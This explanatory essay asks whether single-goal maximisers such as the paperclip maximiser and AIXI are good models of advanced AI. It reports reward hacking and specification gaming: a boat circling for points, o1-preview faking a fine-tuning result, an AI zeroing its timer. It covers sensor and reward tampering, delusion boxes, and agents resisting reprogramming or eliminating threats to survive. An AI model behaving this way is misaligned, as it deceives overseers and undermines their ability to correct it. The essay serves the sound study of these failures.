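# Narrow optimisers and the subversion of objectives: is a single-goal maximiser a good model of advanced AI?

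## The narrow optimiser as a model of advanced AI

A narrow optimiser is an agent that ranks outcomes by one simple quantity and picks the actions it expects to make that quantity largest. The best-known example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary artificial intelligence (AI) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Since the early 2000s, philosophers and computer scientists have used such agents to reason about machines far more capable than people, and especially to argue that a harmless-looking goal could lead to catastrophe. Critics think this model misrepresents advanced AI. A capable machine might make its own measuring instruments give false readings, or rewrite its goal. Training might also leave it with a different goal from the one its designers intended, or with no single goal at all.

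The model draws on decision theory, which studies how to choose under uncertainty, and reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical feedback on its behaviour.

### Agents, rewards and utilities

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent outputs an action and the environment returns a perception. The agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from all its past actions and perceptions. An engineer might write the policy by hand, or a training process might produce it. Each perception consists of an ordinary observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a numerical score for the agent's behaviour.

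A utility function assigns a number to each outcome (or each whole history), with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. In Hutter's framework, utility is the sum of future rewards, but in general the two can differ. Reward is a signal the agent receives, while a utility function can also depend on things the agent never receives a signal about, such as how many paperclips will exist in a thousand years.

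Since actions rarely have certain results, the agent also needs probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the basic slogan of expected utility theory: "choose the act with the highest expected utility". To find the expected utility of an action $a$, multiply the utility of each possible outcome $o$ by the probability of that outcome given $a$, and add up the results. An expected utility maximiser chooses the action with the largest total:

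$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Suppose an agent runs a paperclip factory, and its utility is the number of clips it makes today. It can run the machine at normal speed and get 1,000 clips for certain, or run it fast, with an 80% chance of 1,500 clips and a 20% chance of a jam that leaves only 100. Normal speed has an expected utility of 1,000. Running the machine fast has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1,500 + 0.2 × 100 = 1,220, so the agent does that.

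A second agent has the same machine and faces the same odds, but has a different utility function. The factory has an order for 1,000 clips, and the agent's utility is 1 if the day's output fills the order and 0 if it doesn't. Running at normal speed has an expected utility of 1 and running fast has an expected utility of 0.8, so this agent runs at normal speed. The two agents hold the same beliefs and calculate equally well, but they act differently because they rank outcomes differently.

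Expected utility theory can be normative, an account of how people should decide, or descriptive, an account of how they do decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rival theories, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), lists four challenges to the normative version: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk. The problem of unbounded value applies to an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible, with no upper limit, though popular versions of the paperclip story leave it out.

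### The paperclip maximiser

*Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that a superintelligence, defined as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. It might want only to serve humanity, with no urge to rebel. Its sole goal might instead be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would then resist any attempt to alter that goal. The paper later describes how such a machine could arise by accident, when well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing its goal system. The machine then turns "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories.

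In an interview with Miles, *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom explained why such a machine would harm people. People might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so it would rank a world without people higher. Human bodies also contain atoms that could be made into paperclips. Neither reason depends on the machine hating people or on anything special about paperclips.

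The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* traces the paperclip example to a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, on the Extropians mailing list. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a case in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary from the outside. Many readers instead take it as a story about a bad instruction, in which somebody asks for paperclips and gets them. The newer name reflects Yudkowsky's version by replacing paperclips with tiny molecular squiggles, which nobody would ask for.

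Bostrom's 2003 wording is closer to the first reading, since the programmers make the mistake when they design the goal. The difference matters in practice because more careful wording might protect people from a bad instruction, but it wouldn't help against a goal that nobody wrote down.

### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Andrew Leonard, who interviewed Bostrom for Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014), found the paperclip machine "kind of dumb". He asked why a machine smarter than people would take them literally instead of understanding what they meant.

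The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent's position on one doesn't fix its position on the other. In principle, more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. (An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else.) The thesis depends heavily on the meaning of "intelligence", which Bostrom uses for skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. On that usage, Leonard's machine could understand its designers well enough to predict their reaction to every possible outcome and still rank outcomes by the number of paperclips.

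Bostrom defends the thesis against the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would come to believe certain moral truths, and that those beliefs would move it to act. The objection fails if David Hume was right that belief never motivates anyone without some desire. But Bostrom doesn't want the thesis to depend on Hume. He argues that it needs only the possibility of an agent with a standing desire strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommend. He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning, which is what makes an agent powerful.

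Bostrom allows some modest exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, a footnote limits the thesis to which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. The thesis does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked, and it does not address which goals a given training method tends to produce.

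Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, concerns means. Some things, he argues, would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five:

- Self-preservation, because an agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning the protection of its present final goals from change.
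- Cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning usually means better decisions.
- Technological perfection, in the sense of more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values.
- Resource acquisition, because matter and energy are useful for nearly anything.

Stephen Omohundro had earlier called tendencies like these "basic AI drives". Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Almost everyone with plans for the future has a reason to file a tax return, for example, but nobody has a drive to do it.

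A modest goal doesn't necessarily avoid all this, because the agent can keep trying to become more certain that it has met the goal. The factory agent, for example, has a utility of 1 if it has filled its order for 1,000 clips. Once the clips are in the box, its expected utility equals the probability that the order is complete. If it thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a miscount, that probability is 0.999, and a recount that raises it to 0.9999 is an improvement, as is another recount after that. Bostrom makes this point about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips, and in the interview with Miles he imagines a counting apparatus the size of a planet. As Bostrom says in a footnote, the argument requires that extra checks use up almost none of the agent's utility. If each recount lowers utility by 0.001, that loss outweighs the gain of 0.0009, and the agent stops.

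The convergence thesis has other qualifications. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own. One that faces rivals of similar power, or lacks technology that makes expansion easy, may not benefit from expanding. Bostrom's most dramatic conclusion, a sphere of colonised space that grows at some fraction of the speed of light, applies to a superintelligence with no serious opposition. Later theorems on power-seeking make parts of the thesis precise under stated assumptions.

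### AIXI

The narrow optimiser also has a fully mathematical form. AIXI, the agent that Hutter defines, maximises its total reward in an environment about which it knows nothing in advance except that some computable process generates its perceptions. It considers every program $q$ that could be producing those perceptions and drops the programs that contradict its history so far. Each remaining program gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits, so that one extra bit of length halves the weight and simple explanations dominate. AIXI then finds the policy $p$ with the highest weighted total reward and takes the action $y_k$ with which that policy continues:

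$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k}\;\max_{p}\;\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\,V^{pq}_{km}$$

Here $p$ ranges over policies that fit the agent's past actions and choose $y_k$ next, and $V^{pq}_{km}$ is the reward that $p$ would collect in environment $q$ from the present cycle $k$ to a horizon $m$. This is the expected utility formula again, with program weights in place of probabilities (Hutter leaves out a constant that doesn't affect the choice) and summed reward in place of utility. No computer can run AIXI, because the sum is uncomputable. Hutter shows that no other policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. This doesn't guarantee that AIXI does well in every environment. In one of his examples, the agent's first action leads either to reward forever or to none forever, and nothing beforehand indicates which, so no agent can do well in both versions of that world.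 Hutter also states, as a claim he expects to hold, that AIXI has a stronger property, "universal optimality".

### Illustration, limiting case, forecast

People put the narrow optimiser to three different uses, and an objection to one may leave the others standing.

As an illustration, the paperclip maximiser only has to be coherent and easy to remember. It shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee humane goals and that a machine could do great harm without malice. According to *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a 2014 article in *The Chronicle of Higher Education*, Bostrom used it to show that people are mistaken when they imagine superintelligences as clever math nerds or as weapons in hostile hands. The AI Alignment Forum says paperclips were chosen partly because they were implausible, so replying that nobody would build a paperclip maximiser misses the point. A real objection would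 have to show that the story is incoherent, for example because an agent clever enough to take over the world would be too clever to keep caring about actual paperclips.

The model also serves as a limiting case, like a frictionless plane in physics. A theorist proves something about a perfect maximiser, then asks how much of the result holds under weaker assumptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong uses AIXI this way to defend a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis, giving it as his example of a "theoretical impractical" superintelligence that can have essentially any goal. A proof about AIXI can be valid even though nobody can build AIXI, but applying the result to a real machine requires a further argument.

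The forecast makes the much stronger claim that developers will build systems that behave approximately like maximisers of one simple quantity. Normative decision theory can't establish this, because even if every agent ought to maximise expected utility, it wouldn't follow that a trained neural network does. Evidence about real systems matters most for this claim.

Bostrom offered the paperclip maximiser as an illustration, not a forecast. He told Martin Ford, in the interview book *Architects of Intelligence*, that it was "a cartoon example" and "a stand-in for a wider category of possible failures". Passages in two of his papers go further, though neither predicts what companies will do. In 2012 he wrote that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than one with humanlike values. In 2003 he recommended building a superintelligence around one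 clearly identified top goal, because an agent with that structure would have reason to keep a friendly goal once it had one.

He does make a sweeping conditional claim. He told Ford that if a machine truly maximised almost any goal, not just paperclips, it would stamp out people and the things they care about as a side effect, unless its designers had been extremely careful. The forecast applies only to a machine that truly maximises its goal. Another stock example, which the AI Alignment Forum also gives, has an AI convert all available matter into computer processors to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. In November 2026 AI did help to prove the Riemann hypothesis, without any such conversion. That is evidence against the story as a literal prediction about powerful mathematical AI. It doesn't weaken the conditional claim, because the story concerns an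 agent whose utility function contains only the proof, and success at a proof is no evidence of such a utility function.

### The factory, the camera and the memory cell

Suppose the agent in the factory controls machines that bend wire into paperclips, and the owners want paperclips. The agent can't observe the bin of finished clips directly, so the engineers hang a camera over it. Software counts the clips in the image and writes the total into a memory cell, and the agent's reward is whatever number the cell holds.

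On an ordinary day there are 1,000 clips in the bin, the camera's software counts 1,000, and the cell holds 1,000. An observer who saw only ordinary days could not tell which of these the agent was working to increase. But a photograph of a full bin, held in front of the lens, raises the count and the number in the cell without adding any clips. Anyone who can write to the cell can raise its number directly, without the photograph. An agent that did either of these things instead of making paperclips would be wireheading, which means getting a high reading directly without doing the task.

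Whether the narrow optimiser is an adequate model of such an agent depends first on what the agent aims at. In the paperclip story, the agent's utility function is defined over real paperclips. AIXI, in the same factory, would maximise the reward it received, which comes from the cell. A trained agent might aim at neither paperclips nor reward, and might instead try to keep the machines running, because running machines always meant more paperclips during training.

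The model also has to cover whether the agent would keep its aim, since an agent with access to its own code might be able to replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy.

Finally, the agent may not have a single aim. It might pursue output in the morning, avoid waste in the afternoon and obey the foreman whenever he is in the room, without maximising any simple quantity overall. Bostrom doubts that people are clean maximisers. He told Ford that humans "are a mess", with different parts of the mind pulling in different directions. If an advanced AI were a mess of the same kind, the formula would misdescribe it whichever $U$ we chose. But a factory agent whose single, lasting aim was the number in the memory cell would still be a narrow optimiser, though not of paperclips.

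## What counts as the objective, and what counts as subverting it

"The objective" of an AI system can mean at least four things, and it is hard to assess a claim that the system subverted its objective without knowing which one the speaker has in mind. The paperclip factory contains all four:

- The intended objective is what the designers want. The owners want paperclips, presumably ones that hold paper together.
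- The measured objective is the quantity that stands in for it, here the number of clips in the bin under the camera.
- The scoring mechanism is the equipment that computes and records this quantity, meaning the counting software and the memory cell.
- The agent's goal is what its own choices in fact aim at, which could be paperclips, the number in the cell or machines that never stop.

People easily confuse the measured objective with the scoring mechanism, because the two normally agree. But the mechanism is a physical object. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of board games, where something physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the score. An agent with enough freedom to act could tamper with that hardware.

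Everitt and Hutter (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed such tampering formally (this is the Hutter who defined AIXI). A revised version from 2021 separates the scoring rule that the designers intend, $\Theta_*$, from the rule installed at time $t$, $\Theta_t$. With $S_t$ for the state of the world:

$$R^*_t = R(S_t;\Theta_*) \qquad\qquad R_t = R(S_t;\Theta_t)$$

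$R^*_t$ is the intended reward and $R_t$ is the reward the agent observes. An agent can raise $R_t$ by improving the state of the world, as the designers hope, or by changing $\Theta_t$. The notation has no symbol for the agent's own goal, because the analysis assumes that agents maximise some form of reward. A trained agent might not do this, so its goal must be listed separately.

### Where the chain breaks

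When all goes well, the clips in the bin are what the owners want, the camera counts them correctly, the memory cell stores that count, and training on the recorded total gives the agent an aim that leads to more clips. The kinds of subversion differ in which of these steps fails.

In specification gaming, the agent literally satisfies the measured objective in an unintended way, without tampering with the measuring process. The factory agent might bend thin wire into clips too weak to hold two sheets of paper. The bin holds more clips and the software counts them correctly, but the owners can't sell them.

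The standard real case is a reinforcement learning agent that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. As OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains, the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The scoring code worked as written throughout. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that the layout of the course mattered as much as the points. Without the lagoon, or with the targets in slightly different places,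 the agent probably wouldn't have learned to go in circles, so a designer who read only the reward function could have missed the problem.

In input tampering, the agent changes the information the scoring mechanism receives, as with the photograph in front of the factory's lens. Something close to this happened when researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects and had people judge its success from video. According to Dharna and colleagues, the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

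Input tampering needs a careful definition, because a camera with a photograph in front of it still shows whatever is in front of it, and an agent that turns its head also changes what its camera sees. The revised version of Everitt and Hutter's paper therefore defines tampering in terms of the relationship between the image and the features that matter for the task, such as how many clips exist. An agent tampers with the input if it pushes that relationship outside the range the designers intended. Putting a photograph in front of the camera does this, but turning its head normally doesn't.

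Reward-function tampering changes the code or mechanism that turns information into reward. Writing a large number straight into the memory cell would count. Everitt and Hutter illustrate it with a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area, for a reward of

$$R_t = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in goal}) + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in goal})$$

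The designers intend $\theta_{\text{diamond}}$ to be +1 and $\theta_{\text{rock}}$ to be −1. But each number has a tile on the grid, and it flips between +1 and −1 when the agent steps on that tile. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1, while an agent that has set both numbers to +1 observes a reward of 3. The best policy for an ordinary reward maximiser is to set both numbers to +1 and collect everything. The installed rule also starts out wrong, rewarding rocks and penalising diamonds. A person standing on the grid corrects it if the agent passes by, so the agent can also break the designers' conditions by avoiding the person.

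Goal rewriting is an agent's deliberate change of its own utility function. If the factory agent ranks outcomes by the number of real clips, it could rewrite that ranking to put an empty bin at the top. The camera, the software and the cell would all work as before, but the agent would no longer have a reason to bend wire. The usual theoretical example is Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can change any part of its own source code, including its reward function. Because the reward function is inside that agent and determines what it plans for, tampering with it would be the same act as rewriting the goal. In the factory these are separate acts, because the cell is part of the owners' equipment.

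An agent can also fail its designers without changing anything, because training gave it a different goal from the start. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known game-playing agent that was rewarded in training for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Unlike the boat in the lagoon, which got a high score, this agent does badly even on the measured objective once somebody moves the coin. The factory agent that tries to keep its machines running is similar, since it would leave them on after the wire ran out.

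### A short history of "reward hacking"

Amodei and colleagues call most of these behaviours "reward hacking". Their main example is a robot that cleans an office. If it is rewarded for seeing no messes, it can close its eyes, which is input tampering. If it is rewarded for how much bleach it uses, because bleach use normally goes with cleaning, it can pour bleach down the drain, which is specification gaming. They also include an agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. They call this wireheading, and it is a form of reward-function tampering.

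Amodei and colleagues grouped these cases because they thought bad objective functions have general causes that machine learning research can study, and are not just individual designers' blunders. They listed six causes: goals the agent can only partly observe, complicated systems, rewards that refer to abstract concepts, Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people use it as a target), feedback loops, and the physical implementation of rewards.

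Later papers divided reward hacking into types, partly because different types need different fixes. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) divided it into reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the reward function, and reward tampering, in which it interferes with the process that computes the reward. Designers can in principle fix gaming by making the reward function more accurate, but preventing tampering may require them to secure the software, the hardware and the human feedback that trains the reward function. Everitt and Hutter kept this division in 2019 and sorted tampering by whether the agent interferes with the reward function, the feedback or the input.

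The division has never worked well for inputs. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) used "reward gaming" for both a boat race and a tomato-watering agent that could alter its own observations. The 2018 and 2019 papers counted interference with observations as tampering. The 2021 revision described input tampering as also a kind of gaming, because the reward function is intact but receives false information. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) treated reward tampering as one of the problems to overcome in solving specification gaming. Everitt is an author of all five, so this isn't a dispute between rival camps. The photograph trick resembles gaming because the scoring rule is unchanged, and it resembles tampering because the agent has broken the link between the rule and the world.

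By 2025, people also used "reward hacking" for language models that cheat at programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test answers directly into a program. *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025) argues that this usage is misleading. An agent that pursued the reward signal for its own sake might overwrite its reward function to always return the largest possible number. A model that writes in the test answers has found an unintended solution to the task, which is specification gaming, and it may not be pursuing the signal at all. People kept asking Turner whether such cheating proved that models pursue reward. Turner drafted a partial concession before noticing that the original claim was about something else, namely that training won't normally produce agents that mainly pursue reward. Turner thinks the evidence wouldn't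 have looked like much of a challenge to that claim if everyone had said "specification gaming" instead.

The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* points out another ambiguity. "Reward hacking" sometimes means that a model got a high reward during training for behaviour its developers didn't want to reward, as the boat did, and sometimes that a model cheats at a task given in a prompt. For instance, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview made the script copy a reference model and add random noise to imitate the effect of training.

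A faulty reward function can reward a model for flattery even when there is no test to cheat on. A model can also learn to cheat from documents about reward hacking, without any faulty reward function, so cheating by a finished model doesn't prove that its training rewarded cheating.

### Habit and reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader, meaning whatever scores or monitors it, and acts on its beliefs about what that grader rewards. In their terms, a model is reward-seeking to the extent that changing those beliefs changes its behaviour. Such a model might want the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

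Reward hacking and reward-seeking can each occur without the other. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has picked up the habit of marking difficult software tests as ones to skip. It exploits the grader every time, but it may never think about the grader. Another model might think about its grader constantly and do honest work because it has concluded that this is what the grader rewards. In the factory, this would be an agent that makes strong clips only because it believes an inspector is checking them. Its clips would look perfect until it stopped believing that.

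The boat race is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that training on game points can produce a policy that collects points and ignores the race, but not that the agent represented points or wanted them, since a learned habit of circling the lagoon would produce the same behaviour. But Højmark and colleagues think a model that uses sophisticated hacks across many kinds of task is more likely to be reward-seeking. That seems right, because a single narrow habit can't easily explain hacks that vary with the task.

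### The overwritten timer

A commenter on Turner's post described a case that is hard to classify. Somebody told an AI to minimise the time it took to compute a function, and the AI overwrote the timer so that it returned zeros. The commenter thought this looked more like reward hacking than specification gaming, though perhaps it gamed the specification "make this function return a low value", and began to wonder whether the distinction was a natural one. Another commenter suggested drawing the causal chain and asking where the AI had intervened, and favoured calling the timer an input, "akin to a camera".

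Let $T$ be the true running time, $g(T)$ the timer's reading, and $h$ the rule that turns the reading into a score. Suppose $h$ negates the reading, so that faster programs score higher. With an accurate timer, a program that takes 60 seconds scores −60. After the AI overwrites the timer, $g(T)$ is always 0 and the program scores 0, although it still takes 60 seconds.

The same act by the AI counts as tampering with the scoring mechanism's input if the mechanism is $h$ alone, and as tampering with the mechanism itself if the mechanism is the whole of $h(g(T))$, including the timer. Everitt and Hutter accept in the 2021 revision of their paper that, in general, whether something is reward-function tampering depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function. Dharna and colleagues have a similar problem separating exploited reward functions from exploited environments,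 and they call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy".

The comparison with a camera is convincing if a separate program reads the timer and works out the score. The mechanism is then intact, because the program would still return the correct score if it got a correct reading. By contrast, if the factory agent locked the memory cell at a million, even a correct count of the clips wouldn't change the number. But if the timer and the scoring rule are a few lines in the same script, the choice of label is close to arbitrary. The choice also makes little practical difference, because the engineers would fix the problem either way by putting both where the AI can't write to them. "Specification gaming" is the least suitable label, since the AI did interfere with the measurement.

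The label wouldn't show what the AI was aiming at anyway. It may have been trying to get a low reading, trying to look successful, or repeating a trick that had worked before. If it did this in ordinary use, after training, there was probably no reward signal to tamper with, only the user's test.

### Whose standard?

All these categories measure the agent against what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues imagine an agent that finds a programming error in its reward function and uses it to get an extremely high reward. They write that "from the agent's point of view, this is not a bug", but just how the environment works.

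Even designers' judgement of a behaviour depends on what they are trying to do. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead. That is a good sign to a researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high rewards, but a failure to someone who wants stacked blocks. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. The move broke so many conventions that some players thought the operator had made a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. Krakovna and colleagues know of no objective way to tell the two kinds of surprise apart. The obvious difference is that Move 37 helped achieve what the designers wanted and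 flipping the block didn't.

Whether a change to the scoring mechanism counts as subversion also depends on who makes it. If the factory's engineers rewrite the counting software so that it ignores flimsy clips, they change the reward function just as a tampering agent would, but Everitt and Hutter call that user correction. If a power surge scrambled the software, it would be an accident.

An agent that subverts its designers' objective can therefore still be a narrow optimiser, like the factory agent that optimises only the memory cell. The boat behaved much as a maximiser of game points would, and even the agent that runs past the coin might be maximising something simple, such as its distance to the right. Of the five kinds of subversion, only goal rewriting requires the agent to change its goal.

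## Maximising a signal and maximising a state of the world

An agent that wants a high count could hold a photograph of a full bin in front of the factory's camera, but this wouldn't help an agent that wants paperclips. Theorists have analysed both cases formally. Their results explain why it would be hard to stop a capable reward maximiser from using the photograph, and what designers would have to get right to build an agent that has no reason to use it.

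### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four agents modelled on AIXI a device that they called a delusion box. It sits between the world and the agent's sensors. The agent's output in each cycle has two parts: an ordinary action, which goes out into the world, and a program, which the box runs on whatever the world sends back. If the world sends the observation $o^e_t$ and the agent has chosen the program $d_t$, the agent perceives

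$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first, the program passes everything through unchanged. The agent can replace it with one that turns every picture of the bin into a picture of a full bin, or every reward into the highest possible reward. The photograph in the factory is a crude version of this.

All four agents plan the same way, but they differ in what they value and how they weigh the future. The reward seeker values the reward in its latest observation, a number between 0 and 1. The box can fix that number at 1, so the agent uses the box. It can still observe the factory, because the program can change the reward without changing the rest of the observation.

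The goal seeker values reaching a goal, such as a full bin, but it judges success only by what it observes. It can succeed only once, and each step of delay halves the value of success. Suppose filling the bin takes five steps and using the box to fake the picture takes two. Filling the bin is then worth $2^{-5}$, or 1/32, while trying the box is worth 1/4 multiplied by the probability that the box exists. The agent prefers the box once that probability exceeds 1/8.

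The prediction seeker scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. A box that outputs only zeros is completely predictable, unlike a real factory with its many small surprises. Like the goal seeker, this agent has to stop observing the world to maximise its score.

The knowledge seeker tries to make observations that rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as possible. Since it wrote the box's program itself, it can't learn anything from the output about the world behind the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that it won't use the box consistently, though it may occasionally experiment with it. They suggest that such an agent may be the best basis for a general AI. But it wouldn't help the factory's owners much, because they want clips and it would study the factory instead. As Hibbard (2011) points out in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the knowledge seeker's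 utility function is very specialised, and designers need a remedy that works for agents with other jobs.

### How sure the reward seeker has to be

The reward seeker may not be certain that there is a box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to one existing, and let $r$ be the average reward it would earn by honest work if one does. Using the box is worth at least $P \times 1$, even if the agent gets nothing when there turns out to be no box. Honest work is worth at most $Pr + (1-P) \times 1$, even if the agent gets full reward whenever there is no box. So the agent is sure to use the box when

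$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

The threshold is about 0.53 for an agent whose honest work brings an average reward of 0.1, about 0.67 for an average of 0.5, and about 0.91 for an average of 0.9. An agent with a higher average reward must be more confident that the box works, because the box adds less to the reward it already gets, while the risk that there is no box stays the same. But the threshold is below 1 for every $r$ below 1. Raising the reward for honest work therefore only delays the switch, since an agent that explores its surroundings can become almost certain that the box works.

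The formula gives the latest point at which the agent switches. The agent may well switch sooner, because both estimates favour honesty. If honest work gave a reward of $r$ whether or not there was a box, and a missing box gave no reward, the agent would switch as soon as $P$ exceeded $r$. For the agent with the lowest reward for honest work, that threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.53.

Hibbard notes that Ring and Orseau's arguments use formal notation but are not complete proofs. The conclusion about the reward seeker is still hard to avoid, because it depends on little more than this arithmetic and the assumption that the agent values the number it receives.

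### When the agent's code is at risk

In the second half of their paper, Ring and Orseau let the environment read and overwrite the agent's code. They also add a fifth agent that values only survival. Its utility is 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise.

They argue that an optimal reward seeker behaves exactly like this survival agent if it knows its environment completely and can fake its reward without losing any information about the world, and if the environment can replace it with only one other program, a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output zero. Such an agent sets the box to deliver a reward of 1 at every step while its own code is running, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. The reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code is in place, so the two agents have the same utility function. Since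 they also look equally far ahead, they act alike.

Ring and Orseau expect learning agents in realistic settings to behave similarly, but their argument covers only the special case. The result follows because the box already supplies the maximum reward, so the agent only has to plan for how long this will last. A factory agent in that position would no longer care about wire, but it would still care whether the engineers might reprogram it. This is one reason people disagree about whether a self-deluding agent would be harmless.

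The goal seeker has a harder choice, because a faked view of the world would hide real threats. Ring and Orseau think it might first find somewhere safe, by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and only then use the box. The knowledge seeker also has to protect its code, which it needs to learn. But it never becomes a pure survival agent, because keeping its code intact doesn't by itself bring it knowledge.

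### Two explanations for the same rewards

Ring and Orseau's reward seeker values the signal by definition, whereas a real agent might have to work out what its rewards depend on. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, argues that a sufficiently advanced agent probably wouldn't settle on the thing its designers care about. Cohen explained the argument in an interview with Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and defended its assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*.

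Their thought experiment removes the usual complaint that the designers picked a bad measure. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that says, with perfect accuracy, how good the world is. A camera points at the display, software reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Let $N_t$ be the number on the display and $C_t$ the number the camera sees. The agent can explain its rewards in at least two ways:

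$$R_t = N_t \qquad\text{or}\qquad R_t = C_t$$

Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model. As long as nothing has come between the display and the camera, $N_t$ and $C_t$ have always been equal, so both models fit the agent's whole history $h$ perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{camera}\mid h)}{P(\text{display}\mid h)} = \frac{P(\text{camera})}{P(\text{display})}\times\frac{P(h\mid \text{camera})}{P(h\mid \text{display})}$$

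and the last fraction is 1. However long the history, the agent's relative confidence in the two models stays where it started.

An agent can run a single experiment to find out whether its reward follows the display or the camera. Suppose the display reads 0.4 and the agent holds a sheet of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It will receive 0.4 if reward follows the display and 1 if reward follows the camera. It receives 1, because the engineers wired the reward to the camera. This rules out the model its designers hoped it would learn, that reward follows the display. In the factory, the same test would teach the agent that its reward depends on the clips in the picture, not the clips in the bin.

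Whether an advanced agent would run such a test, and what it would do with the answer, depends on six assumptions. The first is that the agent can form hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person does. Critics doubt that a trained agent would be interested in reward at all. The interviewer on Hear This Idea made this objection with an analogy to dog breeding. If a breeder picks the best performer from each litter, the breed gets better at the task, but no dog learns that anybody was selecting.

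Cohen replies with the example of an agent that plays a series of new video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must find out early what raises the score in each game, and then do that. Cohen regards this as deliberate reward maximisation, and argues that an agent that found the strategy effective in games would try it elsewhere. Cohen also responds to the critics' comparison with people, who learn partly from reward but don't devote their lives to seeking dopamine. Cohen argues that people are born with many of their desires, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how a pure reinforcement learner would behave.

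The video games show that a capable agent must sometimes treat the score as evidence of what to do. It's less clear that the agent would still value the score if it could get the same score by doctoring the scoreboard, since a person can use the score to learn the rules of a game without wanting a doctored scoreboard.

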